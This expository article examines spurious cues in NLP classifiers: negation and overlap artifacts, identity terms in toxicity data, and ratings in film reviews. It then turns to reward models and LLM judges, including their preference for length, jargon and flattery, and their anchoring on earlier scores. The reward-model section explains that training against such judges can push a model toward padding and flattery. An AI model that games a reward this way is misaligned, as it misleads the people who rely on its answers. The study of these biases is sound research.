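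A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof of this, is poor evidence for it. Its shift of −7.4 points is larger than two of those that passed the significance test, and it failed because the program had only 27 edited pairs. The paper's appendix gives a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the pattern would have passed with the same effect in about 70 pairs.

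The pattern is also a special case of negation in the hypothesis, since "never", "none" and "no" are all among the 21 words. If BERT relies on those words in general, we would expect it to rely on them when the premise contains "all" too. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the published figures imply that only six of the 1,500 held-out pairs fit the pattern, five of them contradictions. One more exception would have halved the ratio to about 5.

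The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are stronger evidence of reliance on artifacts. Both models were trained on the same pairs, with the same correlations, and were tested on the same edits. On three patterns, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points, while RoBERTa's average shift was below the threshold and compatible with zero. Bad edits can't easily explain BERT's shifts on these patterns, because they should have affected RoBERTa as well. For the six patterns on which both models met the threshold, softened edits could account for part of the effect.

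A model may leave a correlation unused for several reasons. RoBERTa's longer pretraining may have given it better ways to recognise a contradiction, so it gained little from these word combinations. A combination's correlation can also come from just one of its parts. Most English premises contain "is", "was" or a similar word, so requiring such a word in the premise as well as "no" in the hypothesis adds little information beyond "no" alone. Finally, if a pattern is rare, the model has few training examples from which to learn it, however strong the correlation appears in a table.

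### Repair by balancing groups

The same code can sort the training data for a repair, an idea that comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The paper used a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds in which 95% of the training pictures had a matching background of land or water. A network trained on these pictures was 73.8% accurate on its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. On pictures with a plain grey background, its worst result was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

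The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This may not fully fix the problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that a retrained model can do better on its worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

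The original method requires someone to label the groups. UNMASK forms them by running each confirmed pattern's code on the training data. For negation, this gives six groups: hypotheses with and without a negation, for each of the three labels. The program draws the same number of examples from each group.

On sentence pairs, retraining only BERT's last layer didn't work. It cost 3.4 points of accuracy on MultiNLI and brought no compensating gain. The best result on HANS came from a method that pairs the main model with a small one during training. The small model sees only which patterns are present, so the main model gains little by learning what the patterns already predict. The method also gives extra weight to examples from rare groups, such as entailments with a negation. The accuracy of BERT on HANS changed as follows:

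| HANS pairs | Ordinary training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fails: same words in another order | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Rule fails: hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| Rule fails: hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| All pairs | 52.4% | 65.0% |

The overall gain was 12.58 points, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by less than 1.2 points. But a model that always predicted entailment would score 50% on HANS, so the repaired BERT still follows the overlap rule much of the time. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points.

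Some of BERT's gain has little to do with finding the overlap rule. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the ten single words most closely tied to a label, using a simpler version of the same training method. No single word can express overlap, yet accuracy on HANS rose to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's patterns under that simpler method. The results also vary a lot between training runs, with accuracy on the first kind of pair ranging from 37% to 75% for UNMASK's patterns.

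### Online comments

The second task was to recognise toxic comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) originally released the data, which contain nearly two million online comments. Annotators labelled 450,000 of them with the identities they mention, such as Muslim or female. The usual test pairs each of eight identities with toxic or non-toxic to form 16 groups of comments, and reports the accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

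UNMASK did not use the annotators' marks, but its ten patterns included words for religions, races and sexual orientations that together covered six of the eight identities. The other patterns included frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". When GPT-4o removed the patterns, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by 24 to 67 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that those shifts are upper bounds for the individual patterns. If a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, and the whole shift counted toward each one. When a comment insults a religious group, most of the drop may therefore come from removing the insult. Interjections had an average shift of −24 points when removed along with other patterns, but when GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect on BERT was no longer significant. The other nine patterns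 passed this stricter test. The same problem affects the NLI results, since four patterns shared the edit to the example about temples in Nepal.

Retraining BERT's last layer on groups formed from those nine patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried cheaper ways of choosing the patterns:

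| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words tied to a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words, with UNMASK's statistical checks | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Patterns from a language model, without those checks | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The single words in the second row were all insults, so those groups had nothing to do with identity, but they still helped. One likely reason is that half of the examples in the balanced groups are toxic, while most online comments are harmless. Retraining on these groups should make any classifier more likely to predict toxicity, whichever words define the groups. That would help with the worst group under ordinary training, which consisted of toxic comments that mention Christians and that BERT often missed. Identity terms seem to add something beyond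 this, but probably not most of the 12.9 points.

### Film reviews without their ratings

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the program on IMDB with BERT. It selected ten patterns, eight of which occurred often enough to test, and confirmed none. Removing those eight lowered the probability of the associated label by only 0.67 points on average. The researchers had expected this result because words of praise and blame express the opinion that the label records.

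This result doesn't rule out that BERT relies on ratings. All ten patterns consisted of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap", and none matched a score. A check for scores is easy to write as code, and the correlation is strong. In the counts by Friedman and colleagues, low ratings have an odds ratio of about 31, while the highest among the ten selected patterns was 6.67. A pattern for ratings would therefore have had a good chance of being selected if GPT-4o had proposed one.

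UNMASK probably never identified ratings as a pattern, because they are too rare. The prompt required a pattern to appear in at least a few examples of the batch, and by the same counts, a batch of 40 reviews contains only one or two with a rating or a similar phrase. Pezeshkpour and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting reviews that contain ratings, and found that BERT did rely on them. UNMASK's edits might have missed much of that effect anyway, because they remove a pattern rather than reversing it, and deleting a rating flips far fewer predictions than reversing it does.

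The small shifts don't show that BERT ignores sentiment words either, although the appendix to *UNMASK* describes them as correlations that models "have learned to ignore". In a review of more than 200 words, the writer expresses an opinion many times, and the edits had to preserve that opinion. Also, when a classifier already gives its answer a probability near 100%, even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability. If the log-odds fall from 6 to 5, the odds shrink by almost two thirds, but the probability drops only from 99.8% to 99.3%.

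### "Idiot" and "terrible"

The largest shift on online comments, −66.8 points, came from the pattern for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Ravuru and Srivastava count it as a spurious cue but accept "terrible" in a film review as part of what the task measures. It is hard to see the difference, especially since "stupid" appears in the patterns for both tasks. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, define a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Calling someone an idiot is rude in the same direct way that calling a film terrible is negative.

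UNMASK has no step for checking whether a pattern belongs to the task. GPT-4o is prompted to leave out patterns that the task needs, but it proposed sentiment words anyway. After that, UNMASK judges a pattern only by the size and reliability of the shift. The researchers themselves argued that sentiment words are legitimate, but they did not apply this argument to insults.

The shifts differ partly because a long review still has plenty of other criticism without "terrible", while a short comment may owe all of its rudeness to one insult. GPT-4o had to remove that insult without using a synonym, and if the new comment is milder, a good classifier should lower its score. The human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label, but only five of those tested the insult pattern, and a comment can remain toxic but become less clearly so.

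Both words are spurious by the strict standard of Gardner and colleagues, but neither is by the looser standards. The choice of standard matters for the repair, because in the balanced groups a comment with an insult is as likely to be harmless as toxic. A classifier trained on these groups may learn to label innocent uses such as "I felt like an idiot when I missed the train" as harmless, but it may also learn that the word is not evidence of rudeness.

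### Swapping one identity for another

A more precise way to test identity terms is to swap one for another and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Dixon and colleagues put 51 terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", because an early classifier had given sentences like "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores. In its training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms reduced the bias without lowering the classifier's overall quality much. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

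*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a classifier's toxicity score changes when one identity term replaces another. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, compared with 2% for "Some people are straight". Training it with a penalty for such differences brought both sentences to 14%. On harmless comments, the average gap in score between swapped versions fell from 0.14 to 0.002, but for terms not used in training it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

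Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the classifier's answer. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that treats the two alike will miss some abuse. Among test comments with identity terms, the retrained classifier missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught, and Garg and colleagues judged that in 27 of them the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. UNMASK's patterns involve a similar trade-off. With the paired training method, they made BERT more accurate on harmless comments than the simpler patterns did, but less accurate on toxic ones, for each of the eight identities.

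Unlike UNMASK, a swap requires a list of terms in advance. But it changes only the identity, while UNMASK's edits may remove an insult along with the identity. Scores from templates may depend on the exact wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) tests rewordings such as "I identify as" for "I am".

Recent swaps have exposed the opposite error, where a classifier overlooks abuse of one group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test for hate-speech classifiers, and filled each with the names of seven groups in turn. All four large language models they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95% on HateCheck. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about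 other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

The models also had to give reasons. Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women narrowed only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance.

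Holding the sentence fixed can also shrink an apparent bias. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess was 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 errors came from slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups.

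## Large language models as classifiers and judges

A user can have a large language model classify texts just by describing the task in a prompt, as Wang and Song did with hate speech. Developers also use language models to judge the answers of other models. Some judges are general models that follow a prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train on people's choices between two answers. A dataset of these choices can have artifacts like any other. If people tend to choose the longer answer because it usually contains more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

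### What a reward model rewards

A reward model reads a question Q and an answer R and returns one number, W(Q, R). Its training usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer R₁ to answer R₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(R₁ preferred) = σ(W(Q, R₁) − W(Q, R₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if R₁ scores two points higher, it is 88%.

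Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high scores. This training pushes the model towards anything that raises the score, including padding. A shortcut therefore does more damage here than in a film-review classifier, since people don't write reviews to influence the classifier.

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't show whether length itself affects the score, because long answers may also be more careful or more polite. Testing this requires changing only an answer's length. That is harder than changing 7/10 to 4/10 in a film review, because swapping one word can't make an answer longer, friendlier or more technical. Researchers therefore ask a language model to rewrite the whole answer, but the model tends to change other properties too.

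### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes almost every time it rewrites a text, even when not asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that this spoils the comparison between an original and its rewrite. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, correcting them will raise the score whatever the rewrite was meant to test. The researchers therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the text again to reverse the intended change, and compare the two rewrites.

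Suppose that the reward is a sum, g(w) + h(ξ). Here w is 1 if the text has the attribute under test and 0 if it doesn't, and ξ stands for whatever the rewriting model changes by accident, such as spelling. For an original text that has the attribute, the two comparisons give

one rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(typos) − h(no typos)

two rewrites: g(1) − g(0) + h(no typos) − h(no typos) = g(1) − g(0).

Reber and colleagues tested double rewrites on an attribute that shouldn't affect the reward: whether an IMDB review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that do. One of these, which begins "It wsa great to see", got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o made it start with a consonant ("Great to see") and fixed the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the "It was" without the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests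 that the initial vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

The cancellation assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute. Typos fit these assumptions well, but other side effects may not. If a model lengthens an answer by adding new facts, it will probably remove them when it shortens the text again. The facts then appear only in the long version, so a reward for useful information looks like a reward for length.

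When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a comparison of unedited answers suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from how people measured it. They also tested a reward model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. It had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complex answers.

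Rewriting a text twice does not settle what a rewrite should change. When asked to make a negative IMDB review positive, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but kept the reviewer's remark about giving it "a 2 instead of a 1", whereas the crowd worker in the study by Kaushik and colleagues had raised the score too. If the 2 remains in both rewrites, it cancels out, and the estimate covers only the sentiment of the prose. A reward model that judged sentiment entirely by the score would then appear to ignore sentiment.

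### Padding, flattery and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o produce a plain answer and a version with more of the feature. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the two. Three people also voted on each pair.

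The researchers report how often a model prefers the version with the feature, and how often its choice differs from that of most people. Both figures are necessary because people may share a model's preference. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The judges stood out on flattery, choosing the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

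Disagreement between the models and people averaged 39.4% across the five features, but some of it may come from how it was measured. When people split evenly, as they roughly did on flattery, a model that always makes the same choice will disagree with them half the time. Annotators could also answer "tie", and the published formula counts anything short of a majority for the edited version as a preference for the plain one. The 60.1% preference for longer answers is hard to distinguish from no preference, since a share of 60 in 100 has a 95% interval from 50% to 69%.

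The edits also sometimes change the content. One plain answer in the paper lists three benefits of regular exercise. Its longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and a mention of the hormone cortisol. A judge could reasonably prefer the longer version for this added information, and a second rewrite that removes the details doesn't correct for this.

All four reward models had trained on the same collection of human choices, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the features in 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that reward models magnify small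 imbalances in their training data. But 54.4% is a weak cue, and a preference for jargon could also come from pretraining. Training the same reward model on choices without this imbalance would distinguish between the two explanations.

They then tried to repair the reward models. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer people had rejected. Further training on these pairs lowered the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on a general benchmark almost unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose by 3.8 for flattery and 4.7 for lists.

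Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The feature belongs to the losing answer in every new pair, so the training lowers the score the model gives the feature. This helps if the model overrated the feature before. But the reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and favored flattery less than people did, so the training moved them further from human preferences. The paired film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem for words such as "horror", which appeared equally often with both labels.

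### Apologies in a test of reward models

Test data for reward models can contain artifacts too. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pattern-finding stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark of questions with preferred and rejected answers in six categories. They did not test a reward model, so the results describe only the data.

In the safety category, the pattern for an apologetic refusal predicted people's preference every time it occurred, with an odds ratio of 161. An odds ratio is infinite when a pattern has no exceptions, so the 161 must come from rounding or from a small correction to the counts, and its exact size means little.

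Refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. If so, the refusal is a valid reason for a reward model to give a high score, just as the word "terrible" is a valid reason to classify a film review as negative. An apology in the refusal is more likely to be an artifact, because a refusal without one is just as safe. To test whether a reward model relies on apologies, a tester could delete them from some refusals, add them to some unsafe answers, and compare the scores before and after.

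The patterns in the other categories were more varied. In the Focus category, most concerned the length and formatting of the rejected answers. In mathematics, a teacher-like opening predicted the preference, and in factual questions, headings did. The Ties category is meant to be neutral between labels, but even it had a length-based pattern, with an odds ratio of 2.0. In the category for following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. This category may have no surface cues, or it may have some that UNMASK can't express as code.

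A judge can also make the opposite error and keep its score when the content gets worse. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) describes a test in which language models reviewed scientific papers before and after edits that weakened them. Overall ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 fell by only 0.04 to 0.07 on average. Edits that damaged a paper's soundness left its soundness score almost unchanged. These results count as a failure if an expert would have noticed the damage.

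### An earlier score in the prompt

Nobody appears to have repeated the original test, changing only the rating inside a film review, on a current language model. In the closest experiments, the number is in the prompt but outside the text being judged. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt either contained no history or included a note that described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a prior score. A program drew that score at random from the range below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

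| Judge | Change in average grade | 95% interval | Change in share of passes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
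| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The effect varies a lot and doesn't depend on model size in any simple way, since it was stronger in the smallest Llama model than in the two larger ones.

The note contains more than a number, so the word "revision" or the attempt count could have caused part of the drop. Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 come closer to isolating the number's effect by setting the prior score to values between 1.0 and 3.9. On a piece of creative writing, the note lowered the average grade from 5.00 to 4.36, but the size of the prior score made almost no difference to the first digit of the grade. On a summary, with the attempt count held fixed, the model did respond to the number itself, and the grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score removed this dependence, but the note still lowered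 the grade by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without that instruction.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on labels. They used messages from marketing campaigns that people had sorted into three classes when a company checked whether the messages complied with its rules. GPT-4.1 labelled 76.3% of 219 messages correctly, but only 68.5% when the prompt presented a wrong label as the result of an earlier check. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without this false result, it changed 17 to the wrong label given in the prompt. When the prompt also warned it to ignore such information, it changed only 7 of 163.

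Deciding whether a judge should use an earlier score is like deciding whether a classifier should use a rating. The models had no information showing that the score was random, and a person who trusted the previous reviewer might also have adjusted their grade. The earlier score's influence is a fault if the developer wants an independent second opinion, as people who ask for a second grade often do.

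An accurate score in the prompt can improve a model's grading. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had language models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with a guide score in the prompt. When the guide score came from expert reviewers, the largest model's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 84.4%. Preiss and Yang also tried all four possible guide scores on each paper. The models' grades matched the guide in 31.89% of cases, which they rightly take as evidence that the models were not simply copying. A model that ignored the guide and always gave a paper the same whole-number grade would match it 25% of the time. The guide therefore had some influence, with a correlation of 0.32, but it was far from decisive.

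The written reviews changed along with the grades. When the experts' score in the prompt corrected a grade that had been too low, the review typically spent more of its sentences on strengths and fewer on weaknesses. The reasons it gave were drawn from the paper, even though the score had helped determine the grade.

The choice of rating scale can affect the grade a model gives. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports tests that kept the texts the same and changed one feature of the rating scale in the instructions, such as its format. On a common scale from 0 to 1, scores shifted by about 0.10, and about 20% of texts moved to a different category. An edit test therefore has to use the same scale before and after the edit.

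### Asking a model for its own smallest edit

Unlike BERT, a large language model can describe what would have changed its answer. If these descriptions were reliable, a search like MiCE's would be unnecessary for such a model.

In an early attempt, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) gave Llama 2 a scathing IMDB review of a film about Ned Kelly and asked for a version with positive sentiment and "as few edits as possible". The model's version calls the story thrilling and the film a must-see, which is hardly a small edit. The prompt also asked about the sentiment of the text rather than the model's own prediction, so a good writer could have completed the task without knowing anything about the model.

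In other prompts, researchers ask directly about the model's own answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighs 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

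Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models on six datasets. In most cases the edits led to the intended answer, but on the mathematics problems most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. The success rate on these problems rose sharply when the prompt still included the earlier conversation, which contained the intended answer. A fair test therefore has to present the edited text in a new conversation.

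The tests described so far measure whether an edit works and how large it is, but not how small it could have been, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would work on ordinary text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using tasks with few possible inputs. In one, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible people, so they could ask the model about every one. They did the same for 1,600 possible houses and 1,936 possible heart patients.

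For any starting case z, they could then look up the closest case z\* for which the model gives the other answer. If the model proposes z′ instead, and d is the distance between two cases, the excess distance is

d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*).

A value of 0 means that the model found the smallest possible edit. The distance between opposite extremes of the dataset is 1.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts, one that simply asked for an edit that would change the prediction and one that asked for the smallest such edit:

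| | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that worked, income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that were the smallest possible, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's working edits: income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Excess distance of o3's working edits: house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Excess distance of o3's working edits: heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |

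When the models were not asked for a small edit, they made edits so large that the prediction was almost certain to change. OpenAI's o3 was asked to edit a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, and 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little to alter their prediction, and o3's edits worked only about 40% of the time.

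Unstable predictions don't explain the models' failures. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. An inability to compare distances doesn't explain them either, since o3 picked the closest of four houses in all of 1,000 trials. In 30 samples of written reasoning that the researchers read, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model measured distances correctly but didn't try to predict its own answer to the edited case, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were another model. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

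Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks are artificial. A follow-up from September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, returned to film reviews and to sentence pairs that a model has to label as entailment or not. Ten open models classified each text, edited it to change their own prediction, and then classified the edited text. With the plainest prompt, this share of predictions flipped:

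| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all models, tasks and prompts, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. The edits were moderately small. The largest Qwen model changed about 22% of a film review, measured by edit distance.

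These results look much better than those on incomes and houses, but predictions are easier to flip with film reviews. If a model replaces most of the praise with criticism, almost any sentiment classifier will change its prediction, so a flip doesn't prove that the model can identify what its own prediction depended on. A stricter test would also give each model's edits to other models. If the other models' predictions flipped just as often, general knowledge of film reviews would be enough to explain the result.

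The study also tested a prompt that has the model first list the words behind its prediction and then edit only those. This made the edits smaller in most cases, and more of the changes fell on passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. According to the paper, the list-first prompt produces explanations that look better but are less faithful to the model. The paper's figures only partly support this. Averaged over the ten models and two tasks, the prompt flipped 63% of predictions, compared with 62% for the plain prompt and 65% for one that kept the original classification in the conversation.

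Agreement with human evidence is also a doubtful goal for anyone looking for artifacts. If a classifier relies on something that people consider irrelevant, such as an actor's name, the most revealing edit changes that name, but the measure would count the edit as a mistake.

### Why the outputs matter

Explanations from a model can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures their value by having other models predict how a model will answer an altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

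gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped both people and other language models predict how it would answer altered versions of the questions. One reason is that without an explanation, the predictors tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. Although explanations helped on average, any particular one may still be wrong.

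An edit search tests its edits on the classifier, so it doesn't rely on the model's ability to explain its own predictions. MiCE, for example, confirmed that changing 7/10 to 4/10 flipped the classifier's prediction. A language model that describes the smallest edit that would change its own prediction produces only one candidate, usually without testing it. Even if its prediction depended on the rating, it might propose changing "outstanding" to "wooden", because that is how people normally make a review negative. That edit might also flip the prediction, but it wouldn't reveal the model's reliance on the rating.

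Running the model on the edited text in a new conversation shows whether its proposed edit works. Running it again with only one of the changes shows whether that change is enough by itself. A program can also report failures to the model and prompt it to try again, as iFlip does when a language model edits texts for a separate classifier.
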